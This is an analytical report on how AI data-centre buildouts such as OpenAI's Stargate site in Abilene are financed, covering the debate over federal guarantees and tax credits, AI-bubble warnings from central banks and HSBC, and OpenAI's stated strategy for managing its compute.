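The first Stargate site, in Abilene, shows how the structure works. Crusoe began construction there in June 2024. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) describes the first phase, a $3.4 billion joint venture between Crusoe and Blue Owl funds to build 206 MW, with a $2.3 billion construction loan that JPMorgan arranged. In May 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced the second phase, which brought the venture to $15 billion, eight buildings and 1.2 GW. The research firm Sacra puts the financing at $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl. The Financial Times rounds the debt to $10 billion and reports a 17-year lease for Oracle, while Sacra reports 15 years.

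The $15 billion probably doesn't include the chips. Buildings and grid connections for 1.2 GW would cost about $15.6 billion by Columbia Business School's estimates, and the computing equipment about $34 billion more. Oracle supplies that equipment, so if the estimates are roughly right, it has more money at stake in Abilene than the sponsors and the bank combined.

OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the joint venture's special purpose vehicle, and the vehicle uses that rent to repay JPMorgan.

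If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent and still have the chips. The vehicle and the bank would lose nothing as long as Oracle kept paying rent. Oracle could pursue OpenAI for the unpaid bills, though it would have to compete with other creditors if OpenAI were insolvent, and it could try to sell the capacity to another customer. Any shortfall would reduce Oracle's profits, so its shareholders would lose first. Its bondholders would lose only if Oracle itself could not pay its debts. How much Oracle recovered would depend a lot on why OpenAI failed. A rival that had taken OpenAI's customers might want the machines, but if the whole industry had overbuilt, Oracle would be looking for a tenant at the same time as everyone else.

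If Oracle also stopped paying rent, the vehicle could no longer pay its lender, and JPMorgan could take the land and the data centre. Because the loan is non-recourse, the bank could not pursue Blue Owl or Crusoe for the rest. With a $10 billion loan and $5 billion of equity, selling the site for $12 billion would repay the bank in full and leave the sponsors with $2 billion, a loss of $3 billion. If the site sold for $7 billion, the sponsors would lose all $5 billion and the lenders would lose $3 billion. Any rent the vehicle recovered from Oracle would reduce these losses. Blue Owl invests on behalf of institutions, insurers and individuals, so much of the sponsors' loss would fall on them.

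JPMorgan was therefore relying mainly on Oracle's ability to pay, not OpenAI's, which is how it could lend $10 billion for a site whose main user was losing money. OpenAI was benefiting from Oracle's credit, and Oracle had to hope that the price it charged for computing covered the risk that OpenAI would not pay.

Oracle's other problem is that its lease on Abilene runs 12 years longer than OpenAI's contract. If the vehicle repaid $10 billion in equal annual payments over the lease, at a hypothetical interest rate of 8%, it would pay about $1.1 billion a year and still owe $8.3 billion after five years. Oracle's rent would have to cover the remaining debt even if OpenAI had paid every bill on time and then left.

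Oracle's accounts show the same mismatch. In November 2025 the company had $523 billion of contracted backlog from all its customers and expected to earn about 75% of it within five years, according to its quarterly *Form 10-Q*. TechRadar quotes Oracle's disclosure of a further $248 billion of lease commitments, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. The earliest were due to start in December 2025, so none would end before late 2040. Because those leases had not begun, the balance sheet showed only $16.3 billion of long-term operating lease liabilities.

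In its next annual report, Oracle (2026) told investors that its data-centre leases "typically do not align" with the length and pricing of its customer contracts. It warned that if an important customer could not pay, Oracle could be locked into paying for space it did not need and might not find another tenant on acceptable terms. Oracle bears this risk instead of OpenAI, though it has some protection because certain customers pay in advance. It could also gain from the mismatch if computing power is still scarce in the 2030s, because it will control buildings that already have electricity.

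### What OpenAI asked the government for

OpenAI had been discussing public support with the White House since at least March 2025. In a letter that month to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI backed several ideas it attributed to the Trump administration. They included "government offtake and guarantees", as well as tax credits and loans to provide "credit enhancement" (making a borrower safer to lend to). Offtake is a promise to buy what a project produces, so "guarantees" may have meant guaranteed purchases rather than loan guarantees. The request for credit enhancement is harder to read as a request for purchases. OpenAI introduced the list by saying that data centres need a lot of capital, especially for newcomers competing with hyperscalers, a description that fits OpenAI.

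A second letter, dated October 27, became the main evidence in the dispute that followed. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote it to Michael Kratsios, the director of the same office. Most of its 11 pages concern electricity, permits, worker training and national security. Lehane wanted the United States to add 100 GW of generating capacity a year, and pointed out that China had added 429 GW in 2024 while the US had added 51 GW.

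Lehane made two financial requests that critics later conflated. He asked Kratsios to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to other industries, including "AI server production; and AI data centers". The credit is worth 35%, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). He also asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers, such as producers of copper, aluminium and electrical steel, and makers of transformers, switchgear, cables and other grid equipment. Elsewhere he suggested using existing federal loan programmes for transmission lines.

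OpenAI asked for a data-centre subsidy in the form of a tax credit, but it did not ask in this letter for the government to guarantee loans for data centres, the chips inside them or OpenAI itself.

If all $15 billion of the Abilene development had qualified, the 35% tax credit alone would have been worth $5.25 billion, slightly more than the sponsors' whole equity investment. If the chips had qualified too, which is unclear from the letter, the credit on $34 billion of equipment would have added about $12 billion. An investment credit normally goes to the property's owner, so OpenAI's partners would have collected it at a site like Abilene. OpenAI would have benefited to the extent that they charged it less.

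### Friar's "backstop" and Altman's denial

On November 5, Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that chips were difficult to finance. OpenAI wanted to run its best models on the newest chips, although older ones were cheaper to finance, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. She said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government for help.

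When the interviewer asked what she meant, Friar described "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said it would cut the cost of borrowing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a purchase that a lender will fund. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied, "Exactly." But she also said nothing was in progress, according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025).

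That night she posted a correction on LinkedIn. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, as quoted in AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). She added that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that government and business both had to help build industrial capacity. The transcript supports only part of this. She had said that no guarantee was under way, but she had also mentioned loan-to-value, a term that applies to individual loans, and it is hard to see why she would bring it up in a general remark about industrial strength. Most likely, she thought a guarantee would be useful but had not asked for one.

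David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that Altman published a long post hours later. He wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, and other companies would continue serving customers, according to CIOL (2025). He said OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees only for US chip factories. Republic World (2025) reported that the company had not formally applied for them.

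Altman saw a role for governments in building and owning computing capacity, provided they also received the profits. On November 7 he defended the request for a tax credit as "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", Babu reported for Reuters.

He was right that a tax credit differs from a guarantee. A credit has a known cost to the government whether the project succeeds or fails, while a guarantee may cost nothing, or billions if the borrower defaults. But both can make a data centre cheaper to finance, and Lehane had recommended the credit partly because it would "lower the effective cost of capital". Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter but harder to reconcile with the March one, which had supported government loans and credit enhancement for AI infrastructure in general.

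### How a guarantee would move the risk

Lenders charge a risky borrower more because they expect to lose money on some loans. They also lend less than the full price of an asset, so that they can recover their money even if its value drops. This matters particularly for chips, which lose value quickly. If the US government promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't, the lender no longer needs to worry much about the borrower or the chips, so it can lend more, at a rate closer to what the government pays.

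In a hypothetical example, a company buys chips for $10 billion and defaults before repaying any of the loan. The chips then sell for $4 billion.

| Billions of dollars, except the interest rate | No guarantee | Government guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 6 | 9 |
| Owner's own money | 4 | 1 |
| Interest rate | 9% | 5% |
| Interest in the first year | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Owner's loss after default | 4 | 1 |
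| Lender's loss | 2 | 0 |
| Taxpayers' loss | 0 | 5 |

The total loss is $6 billion with or without the guarantee, but the guarantee moves $5 billion of it from the owner and the lender to taxpayers. If the project succeeds, the owner pays less interest on a bigger loan and keeps the profits on an investment of only $1 billion. The owner has less reason to be careful, since it risks a quarter as much of its own money, and the lender has less reason to check whether anyone will need the chips. The government could charge a fee to cover its expected losses, but that fee would take away much of the saving.

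Such a guarantee could have helped OpenAI without adding debt to its balance sheet. If a partner bought the chips with a guaranteed loan, competition might force the partner to pass on some of the savings by charging OpenAI less for computing. Taxpayers would then carry part of the risk that Oracle carries at Abilene.

### Warren's letters and the arguments on each side

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios about the issue on November 18 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected that OpenAI was trying to tie itself so closely to the government and the economy that the government would have "no choice but to step in with public funds". Such a rescue would not need a formal guarantee, so Altman's and Sacks's posts could not rule it out.

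Warren's letter partly overstated what OpenAI had requested. She wrote that the company wanted the administration to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries vital to national security, for loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centre investments. Lehane had proposed using the law for manufacturers of materials and grid equipment. OpenAI would have benefited from cheaper transformers and faster delivery, but so would anyone else trying to connect to the grid. Warren described the tax credit accurately.

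On January 28, 2026, Warren (2026) wrote to Altman directly, and this time she described the loan request correctly. She argued that he had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not guarantees for the whole AI industry, which would also help OpenAI. The Decoder (2025) had similarly argued in November that loans or guarantees for the whole sector would shift risk to the public and probably help OpenAI most. Warren also objected to the public taking on risk for a company that paid its employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock.

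She calculated that OpenAI's commitments exceeded its projected revenue by up to $300 billion, comparing $1.4 trillion of commitments with $1.1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2033. The calculation leaves out the combined $90 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2026 and 2027, as well as salaries and every other expense. The real gap could therefore have been larger or smaller, even if OpenAI hit its targets.

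OpenAI's case for public support rested on national security and on shortages that a single company could not fix. Lehane wrote that delivery times for critical equipment often exceeded two years and that China was distorting the markets for some materials. Friar had called AI almost a "national strategic asset". Altman argued that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* countered that the infrastructure was speculative and would mostly serve the company's profits, while the public paid through taxes and higher electricity bills.

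OpenAI's case for government help is stronger for manufacturers than for data centres and chips. A transformer maker may hesitate to build a factory for a boom that could end before the factory opens, and more transformers would be useful well beyond AI. For data centres and chips, banks and bond investors had already supplied tens of billions of dollars without a federal guarantee, and other banks were negotiating to lend $38 billion more. A guarantee would have lowered borrowing costs, but there was little sign in late 2025 that projects needed one to go ahead. If lenders later became unwilling to finance them, that might mean either that public money was needed or that the projects were too risky.

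Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" and asked whether OpenAI would share any resulting gains with the public. Altman had written that the profits from government-owned computing should go to the government, but he had not applied that principle to a tax credit for private data centres.

The White House did not answer Senator Elizabeth Warren's November letter, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). She gave Altman until February 13 to answer a separate letter, which asked what OpenAI had to pay over the next twelve months and on what terms. She also asked whether Friar's recent remark that OpenAI could break even by "pulling back on investment" referred to deals the company had already made or only to future ones.

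## The first warnings of an AI bubble, August 2025 to January 2026

Elizabeth Warren suspected that OpenAI's failure could do wide economic damage. Central bankers, investors and Altman had been discussing a similar danger since the summer of 2025, though most of them were worried about share prices. In November, the bank HSBC separately estimated OpenAI's ability to pay its own bills.

### Altman's warning and Wall Street's answer

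At a dinner with reporters in mid-August 2025, Altman said that investors as a whole were "overexcited" about AI. Shibu (2025) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Thinks We’re in an AI Bubble* that Altman compared the mood to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when shares in internet companies soared and then collapsed, and called some start-ups' valuations "insane". He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Jackson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Spend 'Trillions’ On Data Centres Despite AI Bubble* that OpenAI would keep buying compute because it expected demand to keep growing.

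These views are more compatible than they may seem, because a chief executive who thinks investors are overpaying for AI companies has a strong reason to raise money from them while they do.

According to Semafor's *OpenAI's Sam Altman points to AI 'bubble'* (2025), Apollo's chief economist also saw a resemblance to the 1990s because technology companies' share prices were unusually high relative to their profits. But Fortune (2025) reported that other analysts, Dan Ives of Wedbush and Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners, stressed AI's long-term potential, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta kept raising their spending to meet demand.

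Edwards (2025) took a middle position, arguing that OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue and very fast user growth distinguished the AI boom from tulip mania, but that the biggest technology shares still looked overheated. Revenue shows that people want the product, but not that the company's price is reasonable. At the $500 billion valuation of late 2025, investors were paying about 38 times that revenue.

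Some of investors' enthusiasm for other companies also rested on OpenAI's promises. Oracle's shares jumped 40% in one day after it disclosed how much revenue it expected from its OpenAI contract, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Can the debt fueling the new wave of AI infrastructure buildouts ever* (2025).

### How expensive shares had become

In October the Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system, warned that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), US share prices were about as high as at the dot-com peak relative to companies' average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, stood at 25 times the profits analysts expected over the next year, a high ratio, but lower than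 in the dot-com bubble.

The ratio based on ten-year average profits makes any fast-growing company look expensive, because its profits a decade ago were small. The forward ratio is only as reliable as the profit forecasts it uses, which a bubble can inflate.

Three weeks later, the Bank of England staff analysis *All chips in!* (2025) looked at 30 companies with a heavy stake in AI. Their median forward price-to-earnings ratio was 31, compared with 19 for the wider index. If the share price of a company at that median did not change, its profits would have to rise by 63% to bring the ratio down to 19. The analysis cited staff at the Bank of Italy, who found the prices justifiable if the expected profits arrived. So the disagreement was mostly about future profits, and comparing ratios could not resolve it.

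The 30 companies made up about 44% of the S&P 500's value, up from 26% in late 2022. If their shares fell by 40% and all others held steady, the index would drop by almost 18%. The same fall in late 2022 would have lowered it by about 10%. People with ordinary index funds were therefore exposed to AI even if they had never chosen to bet on it. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) put the information technology sector alone at 35% of the index.

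The committee listed several things that could set off a fall, including slow adoption, stronger competition, shortages of electricity and a technical breakthrough that reduced the need for computing power. Such a breakthrough would help people who use AI but hurt anyone who had borrowed to build data centres. Investors saw an early example in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model and shares in many of AI's suppliers dropped.

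In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) similarly found that prices of shares and other risky assets were well above what its valuation models could justify. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, described another way the boom could end in *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025). Heavy investment and spending by newly rich shareholders could push up inflation, and central banks would then raise interest rates, as the Federal Reserve did by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000.

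In January 2026, the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* estimated that US shares might be overvalued by about half as much as in the dot-com period, because profits were healthier. But the market had grown from 132% of annual US output in 2001 to 226%. With half the overvaluation in a market 1.7 times as large, a correction would wipe out about 85% as much wealth, relative to the economy, as in the dot-com period. In one IMF scenario, a moderate fall in AI shares combined with tighter lending took 0.4% off global growth, which would hurt but would not by itself be a global recession.

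### HSBC's $207 billion gap

On November 24, 2025, HSBC analysts estimated that OpenAI would need $207 billion of new financing by 2030 to pay for the computing power it had ordered.

HSBC's revenue assumptions were generous. It expected OpenAI to have three billion users by 2030, up from about 800 million, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Just $200 Billion Away From Still Losing Money, HSBC Says*. It also expected the share who pay to rise from 5% to 10%, which would increase subscribers from 40 million to 300 million, and assumed AI companies would capture about 2% of the digital advertising market. On these assumptions, OpenAI's revenue would reach $213.6 billion in 2030, slightly more than the roughly $200 billion that OpenAI itself reportedly expected.

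The gap came from the cost of computing. HSBC counted about 36 GW of capacity that OpenAI had arranged, which would cost $620 billion a year to rent once it was all running. HSBC expected only a third to be ready by 2030, when rent would be $206.8 billion, leaving $6.8 billion of revenue for salaries, research and everything else. Before 2030, rent alone would exceed revenue, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tech giants are frantically issuing bonds, is OpenAI next?* (2025). Lichtenberg (2025), in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*, put the total bill from late 2025 to 2030 at $792 billion.

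HSBC could hardly have reached 36 GW without counting the chip deals, most of which did not yet bind OpenAI. This matters less for its forecast of 12 GW by 2030, which is close to the nearly 7 GW planned for Stargate plus the 4 GW it counted for the new Microsoft and Amazon contracts. HSBC also did not expect the full $620 billion bill soon after 2030, since its total of $1.4 trillion by 2033 leaves only about $200 billion a year for 2031 to 2033.

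In this model, OpenAI would burn about $282 billion in cash by 2030. HSBC offset some of that with $26 billion from Nvidia's planned investment and sales of AMD shares, $24 billion of unused debt and equity facilities, and $17.5 billion of available cash. That leaves a shortfall of about $215 billion, close to HSBC's figure of $207 billion. OpenAI itself projected a much lower cash burn of $115 billion through 2029, but Fortune (2025) reported that this projection predated its latest computing deals. The two revenue forecasts for 2030 were similar, so most of the disagreement was probably about costs.

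The table shows how far the gap would shrink if one assumption changed and the rest stayed the same. The two revenue figures are HSBC's, and the rent figure follows from its $792 billion total.

| Change | Effect through 2030 | Share of the $207 billion gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of users pay, instead of 10% | $194 billion more revenue | 94% |
| 500 million more users | $36 billion more revenue | 17% |
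| Rent is 10% lower | $79 billion less spending | 38% |

Adding users would not help much, because OpenAI would need almost three billion more, nearly six billion in all, to close the gap that way. Persuading more users to pay would help far more, but the $194 billion is revenue, not profit, and subscribers who use the service heavily would also add to OpenAI's costs.

A 26% lower rent bill would close the gap, provided OpenAI lost no revenue from having less capacity. HSBC may have overestimated the rent. Its figures imply about $17 billion per gigawatt a year, while the Oracle contract averages a little over $13 billion if all 4.5 GW runs for the full five years. Sites that open late would raise Oracle's effective price, so the true difference may be smaller.

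HSBC called OpenAI's freedom to adjust its commitments an "unknown parameter", according to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*. It thought the larger partners might accept smaller orders, because less capacity would be better for everyone than a customer with no cash, but it expected less flexibility from neoclouds. Whether OpenAI faced a $207 billion funding gap or none could therefore depend on the cancellation terms, which the companies had mostly kept private.

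The $207 billion was the amount that investors or lenders would have to supply unless OpenAI earned more or spent less than HSBC assumed, not a prediction of bankruptcy. If OpenAI raised it all by selling new shares, the buyers would own 29% of the company at a $500 billion valuation and 45% at half that valuation. A fall in AI share prices could therefore make OpenAI's plan unaffordable even if ChatGPT grew as HSBC expected. HSBC thought borrowing was "possibly the most challenging avenue" in that month's markets.

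### How much revenue the whole industry needed

OpenAI's bill was only part of the industry's spending. *All chips in!* cites a McKinsey estimate of $5.2 trillion for AI data centres by 2030 and a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion for AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2028.

By a rough calculation, the smaller sum would require roughly $640 billion a year in revenue to give investors an 8% return. That includes about $508 billion for the equipment, $77 billion for the buildings and $58 billion for running costs. The calculation uses the cost split, lifespans and running costs of the hypothetical one-gigawatt site, where 70% of the money buys equipment that lasts five years. If the equipment lasts only four years, the required revenue rises to about $750 billion, and if it lasts six, it falls to about $575 billion.

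The $640 billion is around 32 times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. But it is not absurd compared with forecasts at the time. HSBC's model put consumer and business spending on AI at a combined $515 billion in 2030, excluding Google. Some AI investment also pays off without anyone buying an AI product, for example when Meta uses AI to sell more advertising. However, the $640 billion covers only the data centres, and AI companies also have to pay researchers, sales staff and shareholders out of what customers spend.

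HSBC was optimistic about AI overall, calling it a "megacycle". It argued that even a few extra basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of growth in a world economy of more than $110 trillion could be worth far more than the investment. But five extra basis points a year would add only about $55 billion to annual output in the first year, and the gain would take nearly 12 years to reach $640 billion. Much of it would also go to AI's users, leaving less for the companies that paid for the data centres.

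### How far the boom resembled the telecoms bust

The AI boom had a precedent in the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable for a surge in internet traffic but built far more than customers soon needed, and many went bankrupt. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers the money to buy their products. When Winstar, a broadband company that had borrowed from Lucent, filed for bankruptcy in 2001, Lucent stood to lose both a customer and the money it had lent.

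The IMF's measurements cover technology more broadly than telecoms, but they give some sense of scale. In October 2025 Gourinchas told Reuters that AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US output since 2022, compared with 1.2% for technology investment between 1995 and 2000, according to Business Recorder's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis* (2025). By this measure the AI boom was about a third as large. In January the IMF made a less reassuring comparison, writing that information technology investment as a share of output was broadly similar to its dot-com level and that its growth had accelerated markedly in 2025. The two comparisons can both be true because the recent rise began from a higher base.

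Supplier funding was the closest similarity, but Lucent had made loans to its customers, while Nvidia was planning to buy shares in OpenAI, so OpenAI could not default on Nvidia's investment in a bad year. Nvidia would be taking more risk than a lender, because shareholders get nothing in a bankruptcy until creditors are repaid.

The assets were different too. Much of the new fibre lay idle, whereas OpenAI complained that it could not get enough compute. But chips have a much shorter useful life than cable, so they can't sit unused until customers arrive. If AI companies overbuilt, the buildings and electricity connections would keep much of their value, but these cost less than the chips.

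Fortune (2025) reported that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the boom an "industrial bubble" but said the investment would still prove worthwhile. Infrastructure can benefit the public even when it ruins its original investors. Cheap fibre, for example, greatly helped later internet companies. The argument is weaker for AI chips, which might be obsolete by the time they were sold in bankruptcy.

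### Whether profitable companies were paying

Optimists' two main replies in the autumn of 2025 were that companies were building to meet existing demand and that most of the money came from some of the most profitable businesses in the world. Demand was weak evidence in OpenAI's case, because the company was selling below cost. The second argument was stronger. Gourinchas said in October that the boom was "not financed by debt", so a crash would hurt shareholders without necessarily damaging banks.

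This was already becoming less true. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September, Meta sold $30 billion in October, and in November Alphabet sold $25 billion and Amazon $15 billion. These sales totaled $88 billion, almost a quarter of the $375 billion that UBS expected the world to spend on AI in 2025 (cited in Raisinghani, 2026, *The AI Gold Rush That Could Break The Bank*). Not all of the bond money was for AI, and the companies would spend some of it later, so the comparison shows only how quickly borrowing had become significant.

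A bond from Alphabet or Amazon is still fairly safe because the whole company backs it. Smaller suppliers had less to fall back on. IEEE ComSoc reported that Nebius, a neocloud that signed a contract with Microsoft in September, planned to finance the work partly with debt secured against that contract. Its lenders were at least relying on payments from a very profitable customer, whereas OpenAI's partners had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to serve a customer that was losing money. The reply about profitable companies therefore held for much of the industry in 2025, but it was weakest for the part that depended on OpenAI.

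Forecasters expected much more borrowing. Morgan Stanley expected outside investors and lenders to supply $1.5 trillion of the $2.9 trillion total it forecast, including $800 billion from private credit. In December the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion over five years, about half of it from outside the companies and most of that debt. Banks could then lose money directly, on loans to AI companies, or indirectly, on loans to the private credit funds that had financed data centres.

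Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) likewise expected the sums involved in the AI boom to push companies from spending their own cash towards borrowing, with private credit playing a fast-growing role. In their BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI boom*, they judged the boom's risks to be moderate.

On January 19, 2026, the day after Friar published her account of OpenAI's strategy, the IMF wrote that debt financing was "becoming more prevalent" and could make any shock worse. In particular, it warned that the cost of replacing chips might force companies to borrow again before their first investment had paid off. It also warned that many important AI companies were not publicly traded, and that their borrowing could have consequences unlike any in the dot-com crash.

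## Friar's January 2026 statement of the strategy

Most of Friar's post of January 18, 2026, is about what people do with ChatGPT and how OpenAI charges them for it, with one short paragraph near the end on the financing strategy. Friar wrote there that computing power "requires commitments made years in advance", but growth is uneven, so OpenAI sometimes has more capacity than it needs and sometimes less. She said the company manages this by "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning", and by signing contracts that are flexible "across providers and hardware types". She added that it commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals".

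Friar published no contract terms. Her wording fits contracts that would protect OpenAI if demand fell short of expectations, but also contracts that would still require it to pay the full amount.

### What partnering saves and what it costs

OpenAI's balance sheet was light because its suppliers owned or leased the sites and owed the loans. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*.

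The main benefit is that OpenAI does not have to fund construction itself. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that price, the 1.9 GW OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost $72 billion up front, more than five times its revenue for the year.

In return, OpenAI pays its suppliers' margins. An owner that borrowed $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site at 8% and repaid it over five years would pay about $10.4 billion a year, including running costs, and would then own the site outright. OpenAI's Oracle contract averages a little over $13 billion per gigawatt a year. If the comparison is fair, OpenAI pays Oracle almost $3 billion per gigawatt a year for raising the money and taking the risk on the site's later value. That may still be a good deal. Ignoring that later value, owning would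 cost as much as renting if OpenAI's financing cost about 19% a year, and investors in a loss-making start-up often want a higher return than that.

Some rivals avoid these margins. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, pays less than half as much for computing power as companies that rent Nvidia chips. Most of the difference comes from Google's cheaper in-house chips, and the rest from not having to pay a cloud company.

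Partnering also makes OpenAI dependent on other companies' ability to borrow and build. Three days after the post, Friar told a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos that cloud partners were "a way to stay lighter weight on the balance sheet" and had local expertise, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026). OpenAI kept some control by specifying the chips, racks and cooling inside the buildings. But she said a first site built to the company's own requirements was under way with SoftBank's energy business. She described OpenAI as "on a journey" and left open where it would be in three years. OpenAI may therefore have meant to rely on partners only temporarily, while it was short of capital.

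### Which kind of flexibility

Friar's wording covers providers and types of hardware. It leaves out quantity, the kind of flexibility OpenAI would need most if demand were weak.

A contract is flexible about hardware if it lets OpenAI take its capacity on a different chip, for example by switching an order to Nvidia's next generation before the supplier installs the current one. This protects OpenAI from renting obsolete machines. Flexibility across providers could mean a right to move promised spending from one supplier to another, or simply having several suppliers and giving the next order to whichever offers the best terms. OpenAI certainly had the second kind by January 2026, after depending on Microsoft alone three years earlier.

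Suppose OpenAI has promised $10 billion a year to each of three suppliers, and demand then falls by a third. If it cannot reduce the total, it still owes $30 billion a year when it needs only $20 billion worth of capacity, even if it can change chips or shift spending among the three. Having three suppliers helps if one of them builds late, goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but not if OpenAI has too few customers.

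This flexibility has drawbacks. Engineers have to make the same models run well on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Broadcom, and a company that splits its orders may lose volume discounts. A supplier that lets a customer change its hardware order will also want payment for the risk of holding chips nobody has ordered.

### Capital "in tranches"

Committing capital in tranches means promising money in stages, where each later stage becomes binding only after some event. A contract that used "real demand signals" as that event would need a trigger, such as usage passing a set level, or an option for OpenAI to order more when it saw fit.

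Of the 2025 deals, AMD's comes closest to the strategy Friar described, because only the first of its six gigawatts was binding. CoreWeave's three successive contracts also look like tranches. Nvidia's planned investment would have arrived in stages too, but each payment depended on installing Nvidia systems, which a company can do without having customers for them. The Microsoft deal is a single $250 billion purchase. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, three times OpenAI's annualized revenue when Friar wrote. Unless those two contracts contain unpublished stages, only a forecast of demand could have justified them.

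It is also unclear whose capital Friar meant, since OpenAI could delay its own payments until demand appeared, but its partners had already borrowed billions.

Waiting for demand protects OpenAI from overcommitting, but other buyers may get the compute first. GPU rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a company that had waited would have paid more or been unable to get the compute.

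### Compute as a portfolio

Friar described OpenAI's compute as an "actively managed portfolio" in which the company trains its best models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. Training a large model ties together many thousands of chips for weeks or months, so slow chips or slow connections between them delay the whole run. A question to ChatGPT needs far fewer chips, and the company can send it to whichever machines answer well enough at the lowest cost. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development and the rest to running its products.

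At Davos, Friar said OpenAI could match chips to prices, for example by using Cerebras's very fast processors for a premium coding product with a high subscription price. She also said OpenAI's own chip for running models had just "taped out", meaning engineers had finished the design and sent it for manufacture.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) pointed out that the most advanced GPUs are often the most economical, and that Nvidia's Rubin can run some work at a tenth of its predecessor's cost per token (a token is a word or part of a word). If that held for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the cost of using an older chip would have to fall by about 90% to match Rubin's. A company that has paid off its old chips can run them for little more than the price of electricity. OpenAI reportedly rents chips mostly on long contracts, so it gets this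 benefit only if its rent drops as the chips age.

Friar told the Davos audience that the cost of a million tokens had fallen 99.7% in a little over two years, from $33 to nine cents. But this compares GPT-4 with a much smaller recent model. Better software and smaller models may explain most of the drop, so the figure is weak evidence of how well OpenAI manages its hardware.

### Does more compute bring more revenue?

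Friar's central evidence is that compute and revenue grew together. The OpenAI rows in the table come from her post. Epoch AI believes the power figures are year-end levels that probably exclude cooling. The Anthropic row combines OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity with Anthropic's annualized revenue.

| Company and year-end | Compute, GW | Annualized revenue, billions | Revenue per GW, billions |
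|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 0.2 | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 0.6 | $6 | $10 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 | about $10.5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 1.4 | $9 | about $6.4 |

Friar concluded from this pattern that more compute "would have led to faster customer adoption and monetization". Later in 2026 she used $10 billion per gigawatt as a rule of thumb, according to The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*.

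Three data points cannot establish that growth in compute caused OpenAI's revenue to grow. Anything else that roughly tripled in both years would fit the revenue figures just as well, whether or not it affected sales. A better test is whether revenue grew faster in years when compute grew faster, but three points give only two growth rates for compute, and those were too similar to test this. Compute grew 3-fold and then about 3.2-fold, while revenue grew 3-fold and then at least 3.3-fold.

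Revenue growth could also drive compute growth. Friar wrote that "revenue funds the next wave of compute". A popular new model could also both raise sales and lead investors to pay for more capacity. OpenAI can influence how closely revenue tracks compute by deciding how much capacity to give free users and how hard to push them to pay.

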